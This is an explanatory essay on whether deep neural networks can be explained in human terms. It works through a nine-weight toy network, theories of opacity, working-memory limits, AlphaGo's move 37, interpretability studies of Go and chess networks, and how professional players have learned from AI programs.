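# Can deep neural networks be explained in terms a human mind can hold?

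## What counts as an explanation, and how much a person can hold

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a position on a game board, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers used in those multiplications are set by an automatic procedure called training, not by a programmer. Training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are right. These networks now read medical scans, write software and hold conversations, and in 2016 AlphaGo, a program built around them, beat a top-ranked player of the board game Go. The people who build these networks can print every number inside them, but in most cases they still cannot tell a user why a given input led to a given output.

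Researchers disagree about whether people will ever be able to explain large neural networks. Some hold that a network's decision depends on so many steps that no account short enough for a person to follow could justify it, so society has to accept not having one. Others hold that researchers can start with small networks, which people can explain completely, and work up to large ones. The disagreement is partly over facts about networks and partly due to people using the word "explanation" for several different things.

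### A network small enough to do by hand

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the philosopher Anders Søgaard uses a toy sorting task as an example of something anyone can grasp. Red cylinders and blue boxes get the label 1, while red boxes and blue cylinders get the label 0. He writes the task as a short list of if-then rules. A neural network can do the same task with nine numbers.

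Let x₁ be 1 for a red object and 0 for a blue one, and let x₂ be 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. These two values form the input layer. Between input and output sits a hidden layer, here of two units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own numbers, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output layer combines the two results:

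y = 1 − h₁ + 3h₂

The nine numbers in these formulas are the network's weights, or parameters. (Engineers often call only the multipliers "weights" and the added constants "biases", but the difference does not matter here.) The hidden layer is useful only because the network replaces negatives with zero. Without that step, the network would compute a sum of sums, which is just another sum, and no single sum can do this sorting task.

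| Object | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Red box | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose someone asks why the red box got a 0. The complete record has three steps: two plus zero minus one is one; one plus zero minus one is zero; one minus one plus zero is zero. Every step is visible and correct, but the record doesn't help the person understand why. A useful answer would be that the network gives a 1 to objects that are both red and cylindrical, or neither, and the red box is red but not cylindrical. That answer isn't written anywhere in the weights. To find it, somebody has to study the formulas and notice that h₁ is above zero when the object has at least one of the two properties, and h₂ only when it has both. With nine numbers, this takes a few minutes.

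A different network gives the same four answers. Set h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = 1 − h₁ − h₂. This network detects a mismatch between the two properties, while the other counts how many are present. Their outputs don't reveal this difference, but it matters a good deal in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internals the procedure it has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore require an explanation to predict the output correctly and to have intermediate steps that match the network's own.

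Training reaches such weights by repeated correction. Suppose the 3 in the output formula is still a 2. The red cylinder then scores 1 − 3 + 2 = 0 when it should score 1. The training procedure calculates how much a small change in each weight would reduce the error, and shifts each weight in proportion. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only the output weights change. With a step size of 0.1, they move from 1, −1 and 2 to 1.1, −0.7 and 2.1. The red cylinder now scores 1.1, which is nearly right. But the red box, which had correctly scored 0, now scores 0.4, and a later correction has to fix this error. Real training repeats this process over enormous numbers of examples, and the final weights can depend on the order of the examples.

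### What opacity means

Søgaard distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. It is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, its inputs lead to its outputs. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data led to its weights. The sorting network is not inference-opaque, since a few minutes' study reveals the reason for any answer. If training had produced it, though, it would be training-opaque, because nobody could tell from its nine numbers which examples had changed them, or how. On Søgaard's account, even a network with two weights is opaque in this second way.

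The word "opacity" on its own usually refers to inference: experts can see every number in a network and still cannot say why it gives the output it does. To find the cause, Søgaard takes a model that everyone finds transparent, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He tests five properties. Continuous values do not make the model opaque, and neither do nonlinearities such as setting negative values to zero, since people handle similar thresholds when they work out their taxes. Hidden quantities without an everyday meaning don't either, since scientists reason with compound quantities all the time. Sensitivity to the order of the training examples makes a model training-opaque but does not affect inference.

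The remaining factor is size, which Søgaard illustrates with a program that sorts film reviews by counting favourable and unfavourable words. For a short review, one can explain the result by saying that these eight words outweighed those four. For a review of unlimited length, the same kind of explanation becomes useless, although the method is the same. He offers the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits that he has no proof.

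If he is right, an explanation of a large network has to be much smaller than the network, which raises the question of how much it leaves out. Søgaard compares the problem to summarizing *The Lord of the Rings* in one page; a half-page summary would have to leave out still more. Removing weights does not shrink a network enough. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of the weights with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

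Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats it as a relation between a person and a system and distinguishes three degrees. In shallow opacity, a company knows, or could find out, how its system reached a result, but the customer does not know. In standard opacity, the system is opaque to its analysts too. In deep opacity, the analysts could not find out, whatever effort they made. Much of the dispute about neural networks is over whether their opacity is standard or deep.

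### Three demands

People who ask for an explanation may want an account of one decision, an account of the whole system, or a justification. An account of one decision explains why a particular input led to a particular output. An account of the whole system explains how it handles inputs in general, including new ones. The first can be much shorter than the second. A decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, may be twenty questions deep and have more than a million endpoints. Nobody could take in the whole chart, but any single decision takes only twenty answers. An ordinary neural network has no such short path, because most of its weights take part in every decision.

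A justification gives reasons that show a decision to be a good one, and a record of how the decision came about may contain no such reasons. Müller argues that when people ask "why?" about a decision that affects them, they want reasons as well as causes. Søgaard illustrates the difference with a doctor, Mary, who has by chance only ever seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows. Eric, who has bushy eyebrows, comes to her with shallow breathing at night, and she diagnoses sleep apnoea. If the eyebrows led her to the diagnosis, they explain it, though the breathing may still justify it. If she then sincerely cites the breathing as her reason, she has given a rationalisation, a plausible reason that did not in fact produce the decision. Eric cannot tell whether he has been given an explanation or a rationalisation, and Mary may not know either.

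Similarly, a software tool that attaches a sensible reason to each output may help a user judge the output without giving any true information about the network. A perfect trace of the network may still leave the user unable to tell whether the output was good.

### Three standards of success

The most demanding standard for an explanation is that one person can hold all of it in mind. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model "simulatable" if a person could take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The term is still in use, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models meant to be readable, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, but he thinks human limits are tight enough to confine the disagreement to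 a few orders of magnitude. He also concludes, though many of his colleagues had resisted the idea, that no type of model is understandable by nature and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a huge list of rules.

A looser standard requires only that people can follow each part, even if nobody can hold the whole in mind. An airliner meets this standard, since some engineer understands each component. Lipton calls the corresponding property of a model "decomposability", which requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. He warns that these meanings can mislead someone who reads a weight in isolation. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy, because the people most at risk are also likely to get the vaccine.

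The last standard requires only that any question about the network can be answered correctly on request. No one needs to have read, or even written, a full account beforehand. This standard is the closest to how people deal with human experts. It is also the easiest to fake, because a fluent wrong answer can look like a correct one, so answers must be checked against the network itself. One check is ablation, which involves switching off or replacing the part supposedly responsible for an output and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

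### The limits of the listener

The first human limit is working memory, which holds the things a person is currently using. In the 1950s the psychologist George Miller suggested that it holds about seven items. Most later estimates are lower. In a common test, a person sees N coloured squares for a fraction of a second, then sees them again and says whether one particular square has changed. Someone who spots a share H of the changes, and correctly reports "no change" in a share C of the other trials, has an estimated capacity of N × (H + C − 1). With eight squares, an H of 75 per cent and a C of 70 per cent, the estimate is 3.6 squares. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, puts the limit for young adults at three to five meaningful items.

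Other tests still give six or seven items. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, gave the same people the squares test and one of its rivals, and the averages differed by only one item. They think both tests measure the same store, but that in the squares test the procedure the person is carrying out takes up one place. Stepping through a network by hand would presumably use up some capacity similarly.

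The number of things a person must relate to one another at once matters more for explanations. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues gave 30 academics bar graphs in which several variables interacted, and asked them to complete descriptions of the pattern. The researchers chose problems that are hard to break into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell markedly from three interacting variables to four, and with five the participants did no better than chance.

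An "item", however, can be large. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people were kept from silently repeating what they had to remember. They recalled about three units, whether each unit was a single word or a pair of words they had learned well. Knowledge lets a person fit more into each unit, so someone who has the idea "both or neither" can remember the whole sorting network as one thought instead of nine numbers. The psychology therefore leaves open how large a network a person could understand. That depends on whether the network's workings divide into pieces that make sense separately, and on whether people have, or can learn, ideas that fit the pieces.

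With paper and patience, a person can overcome some limits of memory, but not of time. The economist Herbert Simon built such limits into the theory of decisions in the 1950s under the name "bounded rationality". Economists had assumed that people find the best option however much calculation it takes. Simon wanted a theory that fits "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms, including man", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. One of his examples was chess, where nothing on the board is hidden and players are uncertain only because they cannot work out the consequences. In *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* (2022), the computer scientist Edward A. Lee says that computers take billions of steps without difficulty, while people struggle with a few dozen. He offers no measurement for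 the few dozen, and a patient person with a notebook can certainly go further. But a billion steps at one per second, without sleep, take almost 32 years. A few dozen steps is a fair size for a human-sized explanation, one that a single person can follow from start to finish.

### The two positions

The argument for accepting opaque networks starts from that mismatch. A large network's output depends on billions of operations, and on weights that have their effect only in combination. Any account a person can follow must leave out nearly all of this, possibly including whatever determined the output. The complete record exists, but nobody can use it to judge whether a decision was right. A short, satisfying explanation is therefore likely to be a rationalisation, and it is dangerous because people will be satisfied with it. Lee concludes that explainable AI is "unachievable in any useful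 form". People have always relied on the judgement of doctors and Go masters without being able to analyse it. They based their trust instead on long track records, tests, and having someone who answers for the result.

The case for building up from small models rests on the claim that a long computation can have a short explanation. Nine weights could be described in one sentence because the network had a pattern in it. A network that does well on inputs it wasn't trained on must have captured some regularity in the world, and regularity makes a short description possible. This argument assumes that humans can understand the procedures that successful networks learn, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture and say that mechanistic interpretability could not succeed without it. On this view, the way to test the principle is to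 start with networks that can be understood completely. *The pea the mouse and the LLM*, a commentary submitted to the web forum LessWrong, takes as its model Gregor Mendel, who worked out rules of heredity on pea plants, whose traits he could isolate, cross and count. It compares the peas to small networks trained on known tasks. Once researchers can trace one of these networks from end to end, they can ask which of its principles "survive scale, which fail, and which reappear in disguised form inside larger models".

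## A Go strategy book against AlphaGo's weights

People have written books about Go for centuries, and computer programs now play it better than anyone who wrote them. We can therefore use the game to directly compare knowledge in a form people can use with knowledge stored in weights. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point that touches it, called its liberties. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

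### What a Go book teaches

A typical Go strategy book contains proverbs, joseki and shapes. Proverbs are short rules such as "empty triangles are bad". Joseki are standard corner sequences that give both players a fair result. Often one player takes the corner and the other builds a wall that faces the centre. Shapes are small arrangements of stones that work well or badly almost wherever they occur.

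The empty triangle is one of the first bad shapes a beginner learns:

```
. . . .       . . . .       . . . . .
. X . .       . X . .       . X X X .
. . X .       . X X .       . . . . .
. . . .       . . . .
```

diagonal      empty         straight
pair          triangle      line
```

Black's diagonal pair on the left is already as good as connected, because if White takes one of the two empty points that link the stones, Black can take the other. If Black fills one of those points anyway, the result is the empty triangle in the middle. This move gains Black very little, since the stones did not need joining and the group's liberties rise only from six to seven, while three stones in a straight line have eight.

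That takes four steps, and a reader can check each one on a board. The reasons also show where the rule stops applying. If White already has a stone on one of the linking points, Black may have to fill the other at once to avoid being cut in two. The fourth corner then holds a white stone, so players no longer call the triangle empty. Strong players do sometimes make a real empty triangle when no other move works, and they can usually say what they gained from it.

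Moves are much less useful to a player who doesn't know the reasons for them. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) point out in *The Game Is Not over Yet* that a player can memorise long sequences and do well with them, but will be unsure what to do next if the opponent departs from them even once.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150 possible games, a number with 360 digits. No computer can check them all. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had to limit its search to a few moves in each position and judge positions long before the game was over. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the two neural networks that made this possible.

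The policy network takes a position and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 160,000 games from an online Go server, adjusting the weights to make the human player's move more probable. The network is in effect a model of what a strong human player would do, and on positions not used in training, the move it rated most probable was the human's move 57% of the time.

The value network takes a position and gives one number, a prediction of who will win. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, in which each position differs from the one before by a single stone and all the positions share one result. The network memorised the results, and its average error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on others. DeepMind then had AlphaGo play against itself and trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game. This nearly closed the gap, with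 errors of 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on other positions. So the final weights have captured some regularity that carries over to new positions, rather than a list of remembered games.

The tree search combines the networks. It starts from the current position and runs many simulations, each of which follows a line of play into the future. At every step it picks the move with the highest score, which in simplified form is:

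score = average result so far + c × P ÷ (1 + N)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Suppose c is 1 and move A has a probability of 0.40, has been tried nine times and has an average result of 0.10. Its score is 0.10 + 0.40 ÷ 10, or 0.14. Move B has a probability of 0.10, has been tried once and has an average result of 0.12, so its score is 0.12 + 0.10 ÷ 2, or 0.17. The search tries B next, although human players would choose A four times as often.

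When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the value network predicts the outcome, and a much cruder and faster program plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results and uses the average to update its estimate of every move that led to the position. When time runs out, it plays the move that the simulations tried most often.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a Korean professional with 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul. In the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Players normally do this to a stone on the third line from the edge, because the territory below that line is small enough to give away. AlphaGo played on the fifth line against a stone on the fourth, and players are usually taught that this gives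 the opponent too much territory.

A LessWrong discussion, *What was so great about move 37*, describes how the expert commentators first suspected a misclick, then did not understand the move, then called it a known mistake, and finally showed grudging surprise. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo won after both sides had used up their two hours. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose move 37.

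That figure allows a short, true account of the move. A network trained on human games gave it a very low probability. The search tried it anyway, the positions that followed scored well, and it ended up with the most visits. *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* (Park, 2022) suggests that AlphaGo was easier to understand than the programs that came after it because one network proposed moves and another judged the outcome, somewhat as a person has an idea and then tests it. DeepMind's next programs merged the two networks into one and played better. Park admits, though, that nobody has proved the original more explainable.

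The account contains nothing about Go. A student who asks what the stone on the fifth line achieved learns only that the move scored well. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen make the same complaint about the programs players use today, which give an estimated chance of winning and a likely continuation but no reason for the move.

There may be a reason to find, however. The Go program KataGo learned its own weights by playing against itself. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) uses KataGo to analyze the game, and KataGo plays exactly the same shoulder hit after first making one exchange of moves. KataGo's method descends from AlphaGo's, so the two programs' choices are not independent evidence. Still, if two sets of weights lead to the same strange move, its merit probably comes from the position on the board rather than a quirk of one network.

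### The weights on paper

The 2016 paper describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The description is detailed enough for anyone to count the weights. The policy network takes as input 48 numbers for each point of the board, which record such things as the colour of the stone there and its liberties. It has 13 layers, and each except the last has 192 filters. A filter is a small block of weights that the network applies to every point of the board together with that point's neighbours.

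- The first layer has filters of 5 by 5 points: 5 × 5 × 48 × 192 = 230,400 weights.
- The next eleven layers have filters of 3 by 3 points: 11 × 3 × 3 × 192 × 192 = 3,649,536 weights.
- The last layer has a single filter of one point: 192 weights.

The total is 3,880,128 weights, not counting a few thousand added constants. The network uses every weight at each of the board's 361 points, so processing one position takes 3,880,128 × 361 multiplications, or about 1.4 billion.

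| | How many | Printed, 500 to a page | At one per second, without sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the policy network | 3.9 million | 7,800 pages | 45 days |
| Multiplications for one position | 1.4 billion | 2.8 million pages | 44 years |

The network has millions of weights, but running it takes billions of calculations. The printed weights would fill 26 volumes of 300 pages, which a determined person could read in a few months. Working through what they do to one position would take most of an adult life, whereas the case against the empty triangle took four steps. This estimate covers only one of the two networks and no search. Working through a search that put a thousand positions through the policy network would take the same person 44,000 years.

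### Weinberger's argument

In 2017 David Weinberger, a writer at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, drew a general conclusion from machines of this kind. His blog note *Alien knowledge* (2017) summarises it: in some situations machine learning is more accurate than people are, and it gets there by a route that people cannot follow. Clark (2017), in *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We’ll Never Understand*, quotes him as calling the way computers justify their conclusions "alien", and as adding that alien "doesn’t mean ‘wrong.’" Weinberger thinks that the machines may be closer to the truth than people could ever be. Applied to AlphaGo, the argument goes like this:

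1. People understand a good move through general principles of the kind that a strategy book contains.
2. AlphaGo contains no such principles, only weights that training has adjusted.
3. The one complete answer to "why this move?" is therefore the weights, together with the calculations that AlphaGo performs on them.
4. Someone who memorised all the weights would have learned nothing about Go.

It follows that AlphaGo's knowledge of Go is real, since it wins, and that nobody can understand it.

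DeepMind supplied AlphaGo with some ordinary Go knowledge by hand, so the claim that it contains no principles is slightly too strong. Its 48 inputs include each group's liberties and the outcome of one common tactic, the ladder. The fast program that plays games out to the end also uses a few hand-written patterns. But this knowledge doesn't amount to a strategy, and it doesn't come close to explaining move 37.

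The more serious problem is that the argument applies equally well to the nine-weight sorting network, which people understand perfectly. Memorising its weights would teach nobody how to sort, yet "both or neither" explains everything it does. Reading AlphaGo's weights is also useless, but the argument still needs the premise that no shorter, more useful account of them exists.

Weinberger's later work gives some support for that premise. In *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding*, Weinberger (2019) says that machine learning has made people confront how intricate the everyday world is, and that benefiting from it means no longer insisting on always understanding. In *Knowing without Understanding*, the slides for a talk, Weinberger (2023) goes further and describes AI as benefiting from "everything affecting everything else". If the world is like that, short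 principles were always a simplification, and a machine that does without them will do better. Go offers some evidence for this. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen write that a program's better move usually comes from judging the whole board, whereas human players reason about one region at a time. The argument against the empty triangle, for example, involves four of the board's 361 points.

### Knowing everything the best program knows

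In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Filan proposed a challenge that bears on the missing premise, which was to know everything about Go that the best Go program has learned. The best publicly available program was KataGo. A person who succeeded could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy such as mimic Go, in which the opponent copies every move on the opposite side of the board. They could also write a new program that played the same way, without copying the weights. Their understanding had to apply to the current best program, not last year's. Filan chose Go because playing it involves planning, while most research on the insides of networks had looked at how they recognise things. He said he would be surprised if the challenge took less than ten years of one person's work.

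Many who replied thought it impossible. The strongest reason was that much of the program's knowledge might be a sum of about 20,000 features of the board, each multiplied by its own number. These are the numbers that best predict the winner, and they need not follow any pattern.

Suppose each of the 20,000 features counts for one point, and in some position 10,020 favour Black and 9,980 favour White, so Black is ahead by 40. Every feature might be intelligible, and a patient person could add them all up in under six hours. But a commentator who mentions ten features in Black's favour has not explained why Black is ahead, because ten in White's favour would have been just as easy to find. The reasons would be true but still a rationalisation. Such a network would meet the standard that people can follow every part, but no explanation of its verdict would be small enough for a person to hold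 in mind.

Chess endgame tables show that perfect play can come in this form. A table lists every position with a handful of pieces and gives the correct result for each. A computer builds it backwards, starting from all the positions in which Black has been checkmated and finding every position from which White can reach one of them in a single move. Next it finds the positions in which every move by Black leads to one of those, and so on until it finds no new positions. The finished table contains no errors, and no ideas beyond the rules of chess and the procedure for filling it in. One person who replied to Filan asked what it would even mean to understand such a table, apart from understanding the procedure.

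The tables do not settle the matter in Weinberger's favour, though. To win with a king and queen against a lone king, beginners learn to drive the enemy king to the edge, then bring up their own king to help checkmate it. The table gives the correct verdict for every position in this ending but does not contain the method. For many endings with more pieces, nobody has found a method that reproduces the table's verdicts. Looking at the table does not reveal whether an ending has such a method, so people have to search for one.

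Egri-Nagy and Törmänen imagine such a table for Go, which they call OmegaGo, with the perfect move for each of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. It would play without planning or reasoning. It would need far more storage than the universe has particles, while the weights of Leela Zero, an open-source copy of one of AlphaGo's successors, take up about 90 megabytes. Leela Zero does not play perfectly, but it plays better than any human, so its weights are already an enormous compression of good play. Whether anyone can compress them much further is an open question.

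A useful principle has to be quick to apply as well as short to state, like the one about the empty triangle. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen note that perfect play could be described completely by a few lines of code that try every continuation to the end and choose the best. The code is easy to understand, but no one could ever finish carrying it out.

### A year's course, or answers on request

Other replies to Filan were more hopeful. One suggested asking whether the program's knowledge would fit into a one-year course for professionals. In its favor, teachers could leave out whatever in the weights is not knowledge of Go and build on ideas that professionals already have. Researchers have since tried something similar on a small scale with chess grandmasters and AlphaZero.

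Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe an obstacle to such a course. Often the human's moves are good and the program's are just a little better each time, for reasons spread over the whole board, so a student who compares the two may find nothing to learn. Play would look like this from outside if the program's knowledge were a sum of 20,000 small features, but also if it included ideas nobody had yet thought of, so we can't tell which is true from students' experience.

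The least demanding proposal was a system that could correctly explain any game, move or principle when asked, so that nobody had to hold all the knowledge at once. One participant said that the challenge was hopeless if a single brain had to contain everything, but perhaps not if there were a reliable way to explain any given decision and the explanations fitted together. A chess endgame table already gives a result for every position it covers, but only a verdict such as "a win for White". To be useful, the system's answers would have to include principles that a person could apply in the next game without asking again. Someone would also have to check the answers against the network.

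### One tactic inside a Go network

Haoxing Du made a partial attempt at Filan's challenge in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), using Leela Zero. Leela Zero's largest network has 47 million weights, twelve times as many as the policy network of 2015. Du tried to explain only how it plays one tactic, the ladder. The attacker threatens to capture a group, the defender extends it to escape, and the attacker threatens again. This repeats in a zigzag across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured. The defender escapes if one of their stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path. Every beginner learns to look for ladder breakers.

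Du built 50 pairs of boards that were the same except for the breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without the breaker and about 3% with it, so its output clearly depended on the breaker. To find where the network carried this information, Du ran it on a board without a breaker and replaced some of its internal numbers with those from the matching board that had one. If the probability of the ladder move then fell almost as far as it would with a real breaker, the replaced numbers had carried the information.

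The network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point of the board. Replacing a single channel across the first five layers, 1,805 numbers in all, produced 79.9% of the full effect. The next best channel produced 15.7%. The judgement is strikingly concentrated for a network that could have spread it over thousands of features, and it corresponds to a standard idea in Go books.

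To see how the channel gets its information, Du picked out 154 earlier pieces of the network that seemed to matter, but together they accounted for less than half of the channel's effect. Du decided against making a full map of the circuit, which would have meant choosing among 10,240 pieces, because it would take too much computing and the result would be enormous and meaningless to a reader. The channel does not detect ladders, since its activity hardly changed when Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder on the board.

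Some of Du's findings are about the network rather than about Go. The network uses the top edge of the board to store information about whether to pass. Du predicted from the weights that the network would be two or three times as likely to pass in a certain position as in the same position rotated, and the prediction was correct. Rotating the board makes no difference in Go, so a course for professionals could safely leave this out. The prediction also meets, in one small case, Filan's demand that a person should know what the program will do before it does it.

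Filan had wanted to understand planning, but Du's result on this was negative. A few channels appeared to play the ladder out move by move, but replacing them did not affect the outcome. The network seems to read ladders with quick rules of thumb. Research on chess has found more evidence of planning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, with the outside search switched off. In some positions the network represented future moves of the best line, and those representations affected the move it chose. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead in a chess network. A researcher may therefore find a real and intelligible procedure inside a network without finding what decided the move.

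### The master's skill is not in the book either

The contrast between the book and the weights is not quite fair to AlphaGo, because nobody becomes a master by memorizing a strategy book. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe a player's knowledge as many small skills that are hard to put into words, and say that players explaining a move often resort to "it felt right". One participant in the discussion of Filan's challenge compared this to moving an arm, since being able to move an arm doesn't enable anyone to build a working one.

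Programmers have tried to build a Go player from the kind of advice found in a strategy book. GnuGo, the best-known such program, chose its moves with the help of a library of readable patterns written by people. Whenever it made a tactical mistake, the programmers added a pattern to prevent it. After a while the patterns began to interfere with one another, and adding more made the program weaker. Each rule was sensible, but a strong player also knows when to ignore it, and nobody managed to write that knowledge down.

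A printout of AlphaGo's weights should therefore be compared with a printout of the connections in Lee Sedol's brain, which wouldn't teach anyone Go either. If only a complete record of the mechanism counts as an explanation, human masters are as opaque as AlphaGo, yet people have learned from them for centuries. Weinberger could accept this, since he thinks a lack of explanations is normal. But his contrast between the strategy book and the weights then seems weaker, because the book was never a record of how masters choose their moves.

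Go masters can write a strategy book, which AlphaGo could not do. A student can ask a teacher what a move was for and get an answer that helps in other games. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen think this is what human teachers still have to offer now that a phone can find the better move. The teacher may be wrong about what prompted the move, as a doctor may be wrong about what prompted a diagnosis. The student can still learn from the answer, because the reasons against the empty triangle are sound whatever the teacher was thinking. They justify the move even if they do not explain the teacher's choice. Similarly, a professional may one day give students a convincing reason for move 37, and it may help them play better, but only examining the network could show whether that reason had anything to do with AlphaGo's choice.

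## What chess and Go players have learned from the machines

If Weinberger is right that nobody can understand what these networks have learned, players who study them should gain little beyond memorised moves. Go is a good game for testing this, because collectors have kept move-by-move records of professional games for decades, and programs as strong as AlphaGo became freely available in 2017.

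### Professional Go after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, the Go program KataGo chose a move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The human's move scores 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo gives the player a 52% chance after its own move and 49% after the human's, the human's move scores 97.

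The quality of players' moves had stayed almost flat for 66 years. After 2016 and 2017 it rose by an average of about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance per move, excluding the one move in each game that first departed from all earlier games. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add up, they come to 18 percentage points against an opponent who hasn't improved.

Shin and colleagues also recorded when each game first reached a sequence of moves unseen in any earlier game. As the collection of games grows, the move that does this should come later, but after 2016 it began to come earlier. These novel moves also got better. Other things being equal, they scored 0.61 points below other moves before the programs arrived, and only 0.09 below afterwards.

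A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as better training in general. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Access to the programs therefore seems to have mattered, and just knowing that a machine had beaten Lee Sedol was probably not enough. The same article reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

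Players are still far weaker than the programs they learn from. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, which follows the game up to 2024, serious players everywhere now use these programs, but no human has ever had an Elo rating above 3,900. Elo is a scale on which the gap between two players predicts their results. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, reached 5,185, so it would be expected to beat a player rated 3,900 about 1,600 times for every loss.

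### Copying or understanding

The simplest explanation of the improvement is that professionals memorised the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero, and suggests that people may be copying its solutions and passing them on.

Shin and colleagues tested whether memorising could explain all of the improvement. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left every known sequence by then. Players also answered better immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would have been useless. To test novelty, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games the program had played against itself,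 dated as if people had already seen them. If players were only repeating the machine's inventions, many of their "novel" moves should then have stopped counting as novel, but the trend hardly changed.

These results make pure memorising very unlikely, though a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice, or the first choice of another program. The results also rely on KataGo's ratings of move quality, so a player who has learned to favour the moves it rates highly will score well even where those ratings are wrong. And ruling out memorising doesn't show that players understand the moves. A professional who has seen a program play the same kind of move in hundreds of positions may develop a feel for when it works without being able to say why, and moves played on that feeling would pass all these tests.

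### Looking for new ideas inside AlphaZero

Go players learned from the programs' moves and estimates. A group mostly at Google DeepMind looked for the ideas behind the moves inside AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so at least part of what it knows is familiar to people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; first version 2023) looked for concepts that human players didn't already know.

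Their method treats a concept as a direction in the network's activity. When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the layer that supplied many of the concepts. A direction is a list of multipliers, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its multiplier and adding the results gives a score that measures how strongly the position shows the concept.

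To find a direction, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a line it had explored and rejected. They looked for multipliers that gave the chosen line a higher score at every step. Suppose the layer had only three numbers. In the chosen line they are (3, 1, 2) after one move and (4, 1, 1) after two. In the rejected line they are (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1). A direction that counts only the first number scores the chosen line higher at both steps, 3 to 1 and then 4 to 2. Many other directions would too, so the method picks the one whose multipliers have the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero. It also uses several rejected lines that branch off at different moves, so that the direction is less likely to reflect a coincidence in one comparison. For plans that work by preventing something, the chosen line has to score lower.

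The starting positions came from AlphaZero's own games. Schut and colleagues kept the positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, because finding the best move in them probably depends on ideas AlphaZero learned late in training.

Most of the resulting directions were useless, or applied to a single position, so they put the candidates through two filters.

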